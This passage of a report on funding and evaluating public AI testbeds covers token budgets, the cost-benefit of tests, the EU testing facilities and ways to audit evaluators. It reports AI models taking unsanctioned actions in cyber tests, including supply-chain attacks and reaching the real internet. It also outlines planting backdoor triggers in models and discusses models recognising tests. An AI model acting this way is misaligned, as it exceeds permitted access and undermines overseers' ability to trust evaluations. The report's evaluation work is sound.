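The first two gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 tasks. The small gains on the two software benchmarks are easy to misread, because evaluators already give agents generous limits there. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the institute's work, reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on the same two benchmarks by about 25%. The two findings are compatible because most of the improvement comes before the point where the June study's measurements begin.

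HealthBench is the clearest case where more spending did not help. All six models stopped improving within the usual limit, even though it is tiny. UK AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent can test a program by running it, but it can't test medical advice on a patient. Feedback from testers helped for the same reason. On Humanity's Last Exam, agents gained 15.5 points with feedback on whether their answers were right and 8.3 without it.

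The study counts a run as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later submitted a different answer. This rule seems fair for hacking, where an intruder can usually tell whether an attack has worked, but it is too generous for advice that the user can't check. When the team scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

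Testers can also divide the same budget among several shorter runs. Splitting it into ten runs raised the share of HealthBench conversations with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%, though a user would need some way to recognise the good one. The benefit was small for software and mathematics, and some of the newest models did worse, presumably because each run ended before the agent had made enough progress.

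The strongest evidence that ordinary token limits are too low still comes from cyber tasks. McFadyen and colleagues reused the institute's data on ten models attempting its 71 narrow tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. Three of five models were still improving on the 32-step range "The Last Ones" with up to 100 million tokens. No model completed that range with a limit below 30 million tokens.

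Other research gives reason for caution about spending without limit. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models on a broad mix of tasks and found that performance plateaus as runs get longer. Agents that made several attempts also had trouble identifying the correct one. McFadyen and colleagues used a single simple scaffold, so a better one might have moved their plateaus in either direction.

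A testbed can easily check for a plateau by counting the successes that came in the second half of the token budget. The June study divides the percentage-point gain from the last doubling by log₁₀(2), or about 0.3, to get points per tenfold increase in tokens, and treats anything below one point as a plateau. If an agent has solved 40% of tasks by 25 million tokens and 43% by 50 million, the rate is 3 / 0.3, or ten points per tenfold increase. The agent was still improving when the budget ended, so the report should present 43% as a minimum. Readers often can't make this judgement themselves, because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed gave no token limit.

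Irregular suggests choosing the limit by the *cost per success*, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Ten runs at $10 each with two successes cost $50 per success. As the limit rises, this figure tends to fall while agents get enough tokens to finish, then rise as more of the money goes to runs that will fail anyway. The lowest point is a good estimate of what an efficient attacker would pay per success. However, a facility that always set its limit there could miss the rare late successes, and an attacker with a valuable target might pay for them.

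### When a cheap test hides a danger

The token limit can determine whether a model passes. In UK AISI's mid-2026 analysis, the best models had an 80% time horizon on cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a government delayed any model that could reliably do a full day's hacking work, these models would have passed at the lower limit and failed at the higher one.

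Low token limits also make progress look slower. Among models from the preceding year, the progress trend was about 60% steeper at a limit of 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. A facility that keeps an old limit to compare new results with earlier ones therefore needs a second series of tests at a high limit.

Prices fall quickly, so even if few criminals would spend this much on an attack on the day of the test, the same attack may soon be much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The price fell 13-fold per year on average, and fastest just after a model first reached the score. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a difficult science exam cost about 30 cents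 per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5 to 10 times per year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an example from FrontierMath, where the cost of scoring about 27% fell roughly threefold in eight months. In April 2025 a model needed 43 million output tokens to reach that score, and in December a newer one needed about 5 million.

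*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline in the posted prices of more than 3,000 models. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models use so many more tokens. Zhu's quality adjustment is sensitive to which benchmarks he includes, but the results probably differ mainly because Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas Zhu follows the whole market.

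Both approaches are useful to a testbed. An attacker can wait for the cheapest model that does the job, so the faster estimates are the better guide to future danger. The testbed has to run the newest models at high settings, so its bill will look more like Zhu's. Cottier (2025) describes the same tension in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. He thinks thorough testing could cost millions of dollars a year, but argues that without it, governments will struggle to foresee what many people will soon be able to do cheaply.

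A tester can allow for falling prices by asking what an attacker could afford at the end of the period the decision covers. An attack that takes $60 of computing today would cost about $12 in a year if prices fell fivefold, and less than $5 if they fell 13-fold. A decision meant to last a year should therefore rest on runs that cost several times what the attacker is likely to spend now. The multiple is uncertain because none of these price estimates measures hacking or biology directly.

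### What whole facilities spend

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. This budget has to cover guidance and standards work as well as tests. If the centre had 60 staff and each cost $150,000 including overheads, $1 million would remain, enough for about three rounds of testing, each on the scale of HAL with eight repeats. In practice the centre can do more with its budget because evaluators from other agencies take part in its work.

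UK AISI has £66 million per financial year. It separately lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities and the ability to mobilise over £15 million in research grants. The annual figure therefore leaves out some of the computing that an independent testbed would have to buy. It also covers the institute's other research as well as its testing. For these reasons, the eightfold gap between the two budgets doesn't mean that Britain spends eight times as much on evaluating models.

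The European facilities are even harder to compare. Their €220 million is a total for four facilities, an average of €55 million each, not an annual budget. It also helps pay for physical sites, which a testbed for language models mostly doesn't need.

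## Covering many models and risks with a limited budget

A testbed's *coverage* is the share of relevant models, versions, uses and risks that it tests. On a limited budget, expanding any of these leaves less money for *depth*, the number of tasks, repeats and hours of elicitation behind each result.

A facility with $3 million a year for runs could afford about nine sweeps like the one Hugging Face prices at $320,000, which tests nine models on nine benchmarks and runs every task eight times. With nine sweeps, it could test 81 models once, retest the same nine models every six weeks as their developers update them, or test one version of each of nine models on 81 benchmarks. Running each task only once would let it pay for 75 sweeps, but testers would then struggle to tell whether a model scored well because it was good or because it was lucky. All these numbers would probably be smaller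 at autumn 2026 prices.

### When a test is worth its cost

A test pays for itself if the harm it prevents is greater than its price plus the cost of delaying harmless models:

net gain = P × D × L − (1 − P) × F × C − T.

P is the chance that the model is dangerous, D is the chance that the test detects the danger, and L is the loss that detection prevents. F is the false-alarm rate, C is the cost of delaying a harmless model, and T is the price of the test.

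Suppose that catching a dangerous model averts a loss of $500 million, and that the test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. A needless delay costs $20 million and the test costs $1 million. (All these figures are invented.)

| | 2% chance of danger | 0.2% chance of danger |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss averted | $8.0 million | $0.8 million |
| Expected cost of needless delay | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
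| Price of the test | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Net gain | $5.0 million | −$2.2 million |

The test breaks even when the chance of danger is about 0.75%. At 0.2%, even a free test would lose money, because false alarms cost more than detection saves. Reducing false alarms would therefore help more than lowering the price, though the testers may need to do both. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a price of $500,000, the test would gain about $100,000.

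The rule also gives a reason to test more models before testing any of them twice. Suppose the facility has tested a model with a 2% chance of danger and found nothing. A second test of the same kind helps only if it catches a danger the first one missed. Estimated before either test is run, the second test would avert an expected $1.6 million of losses but cause nearly $1.8 million of needless delay and cost another $1 million. The same money would gain $5 million if spent on an untested model with the same chance of danger. This argument is weaker if the first test was too shallow to catch most dangers.

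Nobody knows most of these inputs well. The chance that a model is dangerous is the hardest to estimate, and in this example it determines whether the test is worth running. If 100 similar models had been released without causing a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, so we couldn't tell from that record whether it was 2% or 0.2%. Ruling out a rate of 0.2% would take about 1,500 harmless models, and the older ones would be poor evidence about a more capable new model.

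Uncertainty about the detection rate affects the result less. If the real rate were anywhere from 50% to 95%, testing the riskier model would still produce a gain of between $2.0 million and $6.5 million. The size of the loss matters more, because a plausible attack could cost far more than $500 million. If the loss were $1.9 billion, testing would be worthwhile even for the model with a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. The developer usually has the best estimate of what a delay would cost, but also has a reason to exaggerate that cost.

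The loss averted also depends on what people do with the result. If developers ignored half of all warnings, the net gain from testing the riskier model would fall from $5.0 million to $2.0 million. The rule also leaves out some benefits, such as what the staff learn for the next test and the extra care a developer may take when it expects to be tested. The rule can therefore help a director compare possible tests and find out which guess the decision depends on, but it can't establish what a test is worth.

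### Testing in stages

A facility can screen every model cheaply and save its expensive tests for those that look worrying. Researchers have already used this approach to rank language models with Flash-HELM, a method that Hugging Face describes as starting with cheap evaluations and running expensive ones only on the top candidates.

Suppose the facility has 100 models to examine, of which 10 are dangerous. It screens them all with a low-threshold test at $10,000 each, which flags 9 of the dangerous models and 27 of the harmless ones. It then gives those 36 a deep test at $55,000 each, which catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. For just under $3 million in total, the facility catches about 7 of the 10 dangerous models and raises about 3 false alarms. If it had spent the same money on deep tests of 54 models chosen at random, it would have caught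 about 4.

The facility catches a dangerous model only if both tests flag it, so the detection rate is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Even a perfect deep test couldn't raise that above 90%. A harmless model also has to be flagged by both tests to cause a false alarm, which lowers the false-alarm rate from 30% to 3%. These calculations assume that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If both tend to flag the same harmless chemistry assistants, the facility could raise as many as 9 false alarms.

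The main worry is a dangerous model that passes the screening, because nobody looks at it again. Spot checks that give deep tests to five of the 64 models that passed would have only an 8% chance of including it, so they are informative only after several years of results. A facility can reduce the risk more quickly by sending some models straight to the deep test. The most capable new models should be among them, since a cheap screening test with a low token limit underestimates them most.

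A testbed can also use reputation to choose which models to test. The AI Security Institute chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for cyber tests because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released. This method costs almost nothing and suits risks that grow with general ability, but it would be a bad way to find a small, specialised biology model that isn't on any leaderboard.

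Staff can also stop a test early once they know enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that tracks the range in which a model's true score probably lies. It stops repeating a task, or a whole group of tasks, when this range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the test runs to its full planned length. Pilditch explains in *Knowing When to Stop* that optstop keeps every task eligible, unlike methods that shorten a benchmark in advance. It therefore suits new tests whose difficult questions nobody has identified yet.

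In trials on public benchmarks, optstop saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the score estimates. Even a 57% saving would let a facility test more than twice as many models for the same money. But agent tests may have only five or ten planned runs per task, and AISI accepts that savings may be smaller when there are fewer runs to cut. Stopping early is also dangerous when success is rare, because an attack that works once in 100 attempts has an 82% chance of failing 20 times in a row. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. A cautious facility can first run it in "shadow mode", in which the full test continues while the tool reports what it would have saved.

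The last stage is retesting after a material change, such as a new model version, a new tool, wider permissions or a weaker safeguard. A good result for one version may not hold for a newer one. For example, in September 2026 AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Repeating the full test after every small update would use up the budget. If the benefits agency's vendor changes only the wording of a letter, the testers could rerun a few dozen fixed tasks, and run more if the results change. If the vendor restores the agent's permission to edit bank details, the testers should repeat the full misuse test.

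### One general facility or several specialised ones

A general facility can move engineers between fields as demand changes and needs only one set of secure servers. But it is unlikely to have a hospital, a farm and a production line. The European Union chose four specialised facilities, which give companies from across Europe access to such sites in 16 member states. The European Commission's *Testing and Experimentation Facilities* lists them as TEF-Health, agrifoodTEF for farming and food, AI-MATTERS for manufacturing, and CitCom.ai for cities. Each has a budget of €40–60 million. The Commission says half of this comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme and the rest from sources such as national and regional governments.

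Specialisation lets the health facility offer test setups that a testbed for language models would have little reason to build. TEF-Health lists a service in which Sweden's Karolinska Institute runs a company's model on curated genomic data in a secure environment it manages. LNE, the French measurement laboratory, can surround a robot or camera with projected video and watch how it reacts to different scenes.

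The prices are low. These are some of the Belgian ones from TEF-Health's *Unlocking Health* (2026):

| Service | Provider | Full price | Reduced price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model performance evaluation | Multitel | €1,000–1,300 a day | €700–1,000 a day |
| AI model testing and validation | CETIC | €1,144 a day | €858 a day |
| AI evaluation | VITO | €175 an hour | €0–100 an hour |
| Clinical validation | HUmani, a group of five hospitals | €63–265 an hour | €48–202 an hour |

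Ten days of Multitel's time would cost a company at most €13,000. Small and medium-sized firms can get discounts under EU state-aid rules, and in manufacturing the discount can reach 100% of the invoice, according to CIIRC CTU, a Czech research institute that provides some of the services.

By August 2026 the health facility had signed 158 service contracts with 100 organisations, according to TEF-Health's *Impact*. About 95% of the organisations whose size it recorded were small or medium-sized. It advertised 346 services, more than two for every contract. Even the lowest possible budget, €40 million, works out at about €250,000 per contract. That overstates the cost of a test, because the budget also covered setting up the network and more than a year of work still to come (TEF-Health describes the project as lasting five years from January 2023). But it suggests that customers' fees cover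 only a small part of the cost.

Demand can also take years to build up. At the end of 2024, the farming facility had activated only about 20 digital services. By early December 2025 it had negotiated over 450 services with customers, according to agrifoodTEF's *D2.12* (2025). The later figure includes physical services and counts negotiations, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the growth was clearly fast. agrifoodTEF is now looking for ways to support itself after its five-year project ends, which will be hard if its customers are small firms that came for subsidised tests. Anyone copying the European model should plan, before opening, how to fund the facility after the project ends.

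The larger weakness is that the customer often decides what to test. For agrifoodTEF's *Execution of AI testing*, the developer supplies the reference data, the settings and the criteria for success, though it can pay for help with the design. A company whose model detects disease in vines could supply only sharp photographs taken in good light, and the facility would accurately report a high score. The service is useful to a developer who wants to find faults, but a wine grower should ask who chose the photographs. The Karolinska service gives buyers better evidence because it uses data from outside the company.

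The facilities' success stories leave similar questions open. In one from the European Commission's *From Testing to Deployment*, the software company CASP tested a program that plans the work of several robots. The program cut the time for minor adjustments from one or two months to 5.5 hours and avoided every collision. The story doesn't give the number of trials, so readers can't work out how often a collision might still happen. In another, from the European Commission's *Rethinking AI for Cities through CitCom.ai*, a company mapped more than 50 kilometres of cycle routes for the Belgian city of Mechelen. The city can use the map to plan repairs, but the article gives no error rate. When a reader asked how the testers had designed their validation, the reply recommended the service catalogue.

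Specialised facilities can also fall behind when the technology changes. The farming service takes models in formats such as PyTorch or scikit-learn, so a company that builds its product on a rented language model may have no file to submit. The European Commission (2026) is upgrading the existing facilities to validate generative AI applications. If each of the four facilities built its own scaffold, autograder and secure way to test agents, they would pay for much of the same work four times. A coordination project is meant to prevent this duplication, according to Adra's *CoordinaTEF*.

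Splitting the work by field also leaves nobody clearly responsible for a risk shared by all of them. The health facility might find that a language model summarises scans well, and the farming facility might find that it gives good advice on irrigation, while neither checks whether it can help someone build a weapon. A sensible arrangement is for one central team to test general models for dangerous abilities and maintain the shared software, while hospitals, farms and factories test the products built on those models.

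### What still goes untested

The NSA-led process in the US has this kind of gap because it covers only cyber capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that officials finished the framework on time in August and were discussing the next steps. A model that is mediocre at hacking but excellent at biology would fall below the threshold, however dangerous it was. NIST's testing centre might still examine such a model, since its own voluntary agreements allow it to test for biological and chemical risks.

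Testing time is also short. A developer may give the government up to 30 days with a covered model. Even agrifoodTEF's much simpler service needs 28 to 42 days, because it asks customers to submit a model at least two weeks before a test that typically takes two to four weeks.

Testing teams may also have to test several models at once. If five developers each release a qualifying model every eight weeks and allow 30 days of access, the government will have an average of between two and three models to test at any time. A single team would have less than two weeks for each. Staff can save time by building and checking their tests before a model arrives and trying them on an earlier version. However, AISI notes that useful tests are getting longer while faster release cycles leave less time to run them, so preparation alone may not be enough.

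A developer can also add a tool or relax a filter the day after testing ends, and the testers may never find out. The access agreement should therefore require the developer to report material changes.

### A case with one week to test

Models with public weights are the hardest to cover, as the British and American institutes found in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, but they had to narrow its scope considerably to finish within a week of the release.

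Because of how Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the testers could run only a few cyber tests. One was ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among models with public weights. But it never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, which the most capable models achieved on an average of 20 tasks.

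The institutes also gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at "The Last Ones", the simulated company network. It finished the attack once and reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the best American models, which the institutes tested with their safeguards off, averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

The conclusion that Kimi K3 was well behind the best models looks sound, because it trailed them by a wide margin on both tests. Its absolute ability is much less certain. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%, and an attacker can keep trying. The institutes also estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error was wider than for other models.

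The assessment left out biological and chemical risks. CAISI had covered more subjects when it evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. For that evaluation, NIST lists software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics as well as cyber skills. The AI Security Institute planned to test Kimi K3 on its own narrow tasks and ranges once the weights were public.

Moonshot later released the weights, and other people can now run the model on their own machines, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so a test warning prevents less harm if it comes after the release, but it can still help defenders. A small company with a weakly protected network could learn from the July assessment that a freely available model can sometimes take over such a network once it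 has got in.

Publishing a model's weights also multiplies the versions to test, since anyone can train the model further or remove its safeguards. Testers can't examine every variant, but they can make the most dangerous one they can and use its score as a rough guide to the rest. They don't need the developer's permission, and the original weights don't change, so they can test them again when they have better tests.

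Testing a few leading closed models in depth also gives a facility some time to prepare for models with public weights that nobody has released yet. In July AISI reported that recent models with public weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If a facility finds a dangerous ability in a closed model in January, it should expect people to be able to download a model with a similar ability by the summer. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, so facilities may be getting less time to prepare.

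### Ways to stretch the budget

Facilities can save money by reusing records of one another's test runs, as the EvalEval Coalition recommends. According to Hugging Face, the coalition's common format, Every Eval Ever, comes with software that converts records from widely used testing tools, including the UK institute's Inspect.

Teams that reuse shared test records can also inherit their mistakes. On two of the benchmarks in the HAL project, errors in the test environment occurred in about 40% of runs. A team that reused only the scores would inherit any inaccuracies these errors caused, while a team that read the records could find them. Facilities whose records are too sensitive to publish could still list the models, versions and settings they have tested, which would prevent some duplication.

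Countries can also divide the work. AISI has announced agreements with American, French, German and Australian partners, and in 2025 it took part in an international exercise that tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cyber risks. If two institutes each needed results on ten risks, they could each take four different ones and both test the remaining two, so each would run six sets of tests instead of ten.

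But each institute would then depend on the other's competence and goodwill. A government may withhold a classified result, or cut its institute's budget without consulting its partner. Repeating tests independently also catches errors, so both institutes should test the most serious risks. They should swap the remaining risks every year or two so that neither loses the ability to test them.

Developers could pay instead, which is a third option. They can afford to, and if a testbed's income rose with the number of models, it could keep up with faster releases. But a testbed that needs a developer's next payment has a reason to be lenient, just as an auditor does when the developer chooses and pays it. A compulsory levy that developers paid into a common fund, whatever their results, would weaken that incentive, though it would probably need legislation.

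Who pays can also determine who gets tested. The European facilities partly subsidise developers with public money, and they mostly serve the small firms that apply, which may not have the riskiest products. If developers paid for each test, the facility would tend to test companies with large budgets and products they wanted to advertise. Either way, a testbed needs some money that no customer controls, so that it can test a model like Kimi K3 in the week it appears.

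## Checking whether the testbed does its job

A testbed can easily fill an annual report with counts of models tested, reports written and customers served. These figures measure activity, but not whether the tests find real dangers or whether anyone acts on the findings. On a fixed budget, more activity can make both less likely.

Suppose a facility has $6 million a year and 20 technical staff who each work 200 days. It tests 12 models in its first year. The funder complains that this is too few, so the next year it tests 40. (All these figures are invented.)

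| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 12 | 40 |
| Staff days per model | 333 | 100 |
| Cost per report | $500,000 | $150,000 |
| Planted flaws found, of 20 | 16 | 9 |
| Decisions informed | 9 | 6 |
| Cost per decision informed | $667,000 | $1,000,000 |

With less time for each model, the staff cut back on elicitation and reading the records, because few people outside would notice. They also pick models that are easy to get, such as minor updates from helpful developers, but few decisions depend on those. The cost per report falls by 70%, but the cost per decision informed (one that a different result would have changed) rises by half.

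### Seven measures

| Measure | How to collect it | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the facility's own earlier result | A second team repeats one test in ten from scratch, without seeing the first score | Repeat only the simplest tests, or reuse the first team's set-up |
| Agreement between facilities | Two facilities test the same version separately and exchange results only at the end | Share a scaffold and an autograder, so that both make the same mistakes |
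| Planted flaws found | Outsiders submit altered models among the real ones | Flag every model, or learn to recognise the altered ones |
| Match between predictions and later incidents | Staff record dated probabilities, and someone else scores them | Predict only near-certainties |
| Time to report | Count the days from usable access to a finding that an official can use | Start the clock late, or send a thin first report |
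| Decisions changed | The official writes down her plan before she reads the report | Favour alarming findings, which change more plans |
| Cost per decision informed | Divide all spending by the number of decisions that a different result would have changed | Count trivial decisions |

A new facility could start with repeats, time to report and decisions changed, which need little outside help.

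### Repeating a test

A repeat is most informative if the second team makes all the choices again, including which records to read. In 2026, Anthropic searched its own cyber tests for cases in which a model had reached the real internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 run records, which found three incidents. The search had left out a set of records in which the model also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while assembling material for METR and found a fourth incident there, which a second team searching the same 141,000 records would also have missed.

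Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million records to Claude for review. The search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but with only four known incidents to test the search on, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 40%.

Two teams that read the same records can also estimate how many faults they both missed. If one team finds *a* faults, the other finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same, the total is roughly *a* × *b* / *c*. Suppose the teams find 20 and 15 faults, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 25. Together they found 23, so they missed about two. This works only if the teams find faults independently. If both notice the obvious faults and overlook the subtle ones, the estimate will be too low.

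### Comparing facilities

Two facilities can disagree by chance, especially about behaviour that appears only in some runs. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If that is the true rate, a second facility doing five independent runs would have a 31% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions. The institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of the incident. Separate analyses of the same records can reveal differences in judgement without the chance variation that new runs would add.

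When the gap between two facilities' results is too large to put down to chance, they can swap parts of their set-ups to find the cause. Suppose two facilities test the same model on 100 independent tasks, and the first reports a 64% success rate and the second 46%, a gap of more than two and a half standard errors. The first facility then repeats the test with the second's scaffold and gets 47%, so the scaffold probably explains most of the difference.

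The international network of government institutes has run three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first in November 2024. It tested one model, and the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, described it as a proof of concept. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second in February 2025, which compared results across languages and compared AI graders with human ones (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

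UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, published in July 2025, describes the third exercise, which covered agents and had two parts. In one, Singapore led tests for data leaks and fraud, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Two models acted as agents, two others graded them, and people checked the grades in their own languages. The two graders disagreed with the people about 23% and 28% of the time. In most languages the AI graders were more lenient, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies.

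Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cyber tests on two open-source models. They first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, to make sure their set-ups were consistent, and then each changed different settings. Raising the *temperature*, which controls randomness, made one model worse but hardly affected the other. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, though these models were weaker than the ones that later benefited from larger limits. The agents also ran into faults in the simulated machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

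These exercises are better evidence about methods than about whether the institutes can reproduce one another's results. The institutes mostly divided the work among themselves, and UK AISI acknowledges that the cyber part covered few models and had limited statistical power. The findings also show why agreement alone doesn't establish that a score is right, since two institutes that used the same lenient grader or the same faulty machines could agree on a wrong one. A stricter exercise would give every institute the same model and question, let each build its own test, and keep the results sealed until all had finished.

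### Planting flaws

Repeats and comparisons can't reveal a danger that everyone overlooks. For that, someone has to plant a flaw whose location is known. An outside team could proceed like this:

1. Take a model with public weights and train it to misbehave in one situation, for example by giving dangerous advice after a certain phrase.
2. Make a harmless twin with the same amount of extra training, so that testers can't simply look for signs of retraining.
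3. Submit both through the normal process, with ordinary information packets, at different times of the year.
4. Reveal which was which only after the facility has reported on both.

Suppose the facility catches 14 of 20 altered models and wrongly flags 3 of their 20 unaltered twins. Its detection rate is 70%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, and its false-alarm rate is 15%. Its score is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, or 55 percentage points. A facility that flagged every model would score zero because both rates would be 100%.

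Forty extra tests would use up most facilities' budgets. A cheaper option is to plant faults in the test materials. Before the benefits agency's test, a manager could damage a few attachments or leave an answer in an old case note, then see whether the staff find the fault when they read the records. This checks how well the staff review records, but not whether they can draw out a hidden skill. The manager also has to correct the scores afterwards.

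### Predictions and decisions

Suppose the testers estimate, for each of ten models, the chance that someone will publish a way around its safeguards within six months. They give two models 80% and the other eight 10%. Six months later, workarounds have been published for one model in each group. Scoring each forecast by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, as NIST does for quantum dots, gives an average of 0.156, where lower is better. A forecast of 20% for every model would have scored 0.160, so the testing added very little.

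If a developer fixes a problem because the testers warned about it, the incident they predicted never happens and their forecast can look wrong. The testers can partly avoid this by forecasting things that a warning is unlikely to prevent, such as how soon a model with public weights will match a closed one on cyber tasks.

Finding out whether a test changed a decision requires a record of what the decision-maker planned beforehand. The benefits official would write down that she intends to let the agent sort claims alone from 1 March. If, after reading the report, she has caseworkers check every claim for urgency, her decision has clearly changed. A report that confirmed her plan could have been just as useful, if a bad result would have stopped her. Counting the decisions a test informed, as well as those it changed, reduces the incentive to write alarming reports.

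### What funders ask for

TEF-Health, the EU's health testing facility, counts service contracts, client organisations and services on offer. agrifoodTEF, the farming equivalent, counts the services it has negotiated. These indicators measure demand, which suits facilities that exist partly to help small companies, but a facility could do well on all of them without finding a single fault. A year after each test, the facilities could ask the customer what it changed in the product and which faults appeared later that the test had missed.

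The U.S. Senate bill of 2025 would require more. Its working group would have to identify metrics for assessing the pilot programme itself, and the Commerce Department would publish them as part of the group's strategy. The bill does not name any metrics. People from government, industry and universities would review the test results. NIST's director would report to Congress within 180 days of completing the first demonstration and its accompanying standards.

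The bill's reporting requirement has several weaknesses. The report has no fixed deadline because the bill sets no date for completing the demonstration. The report must cover the director's findings, changes to the plan, the money and staff needed, and recommendations for new laws, but it doesn't have to cover the pilot's results on its own metrics. The person who runs the pilot also writes the report. Congress could fix this by requiring those results every year and having its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, check them.

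### Outsiders judging the methods

An outside reviewer can ask whether an evaluator's methods would have revealed a danger if there had been one. METR did this in October 2026 for Anthropic, which evaluates its own models. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic bases its argument on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

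Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

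This criticism matters even if the verdict was right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the evaluator's method correctly clears 95% of safe models. A favourable report lowers the chance of danger to only 8.6% if the method also clears 80% of dangerous models, but to 2.3% if it clears just 20% of them. The report would read the same in both cases. Planting flaws in models is one way to find out how often the method clears dangerous ones.

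Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after the company commented. However, the public version of Anthropic's report left out examples that had led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so readers got the criticism without all of the evidence for it.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), including extensive private data and the internal report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. That disagreement is more useful than a general doubt about methods, because crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger action. The review was published on 5 November, just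 over 16 weeks after 15 July.

Reviews like these can change what an evaluator publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. METR released its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. A testbed's own reviewers could do the same, so readers could see how much the evaluator's reply changed the reviewers' minds.

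### The argument over secrecy

Most of these checks require outsiders to see the facility's work, and the US government has made that harder. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a reported instruction to the Commerce Department's testing centre, now CAISSI, to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The centre still released assessments of two Chinese models in July.

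The White House has also withheld the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, CBS News reported. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for information about it. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) covers the allegation that the framework could be used to hide corruption. The government released 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group in September.

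Testbeds have good security reasons to keep some things secret. Developers can train models on published tasks, and a detailed record of a successful attack may help someone repeat it. Criminals could use a report that ranks models by hacking skill to choose one. A developer that knows the exact threshold can adjust a model to score just below it. Companies may also share less with a government that might publish their secrets.

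But secrecy keeps outsiders from spotting and correcting mistakes. Outsiders can see NIST's odd weighting of false alarms in its public-safety test only because NIST published the formula. Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to soften a report about a favoured company, and it leaves hospitals and utilities without warnings they could act on. The Associated Press story that ABC News carried contrasts AI testing with car safety, where government researchers share crash-test data with the public. The comparison is only partly fair, because a hacking report might help an attacker, while crash data is of little use to someone who wants to cause a crash.

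Security is a much stronger reason to keep tasks and attack records secret than to keep the rules of the process secret. Publishing who decides, how long a review may take and how a developer can appeal would give a hacker nothing useful. If the White House framework contains thresholds or test details, the government could remove those and release the rest.

### Between publishing and hiding

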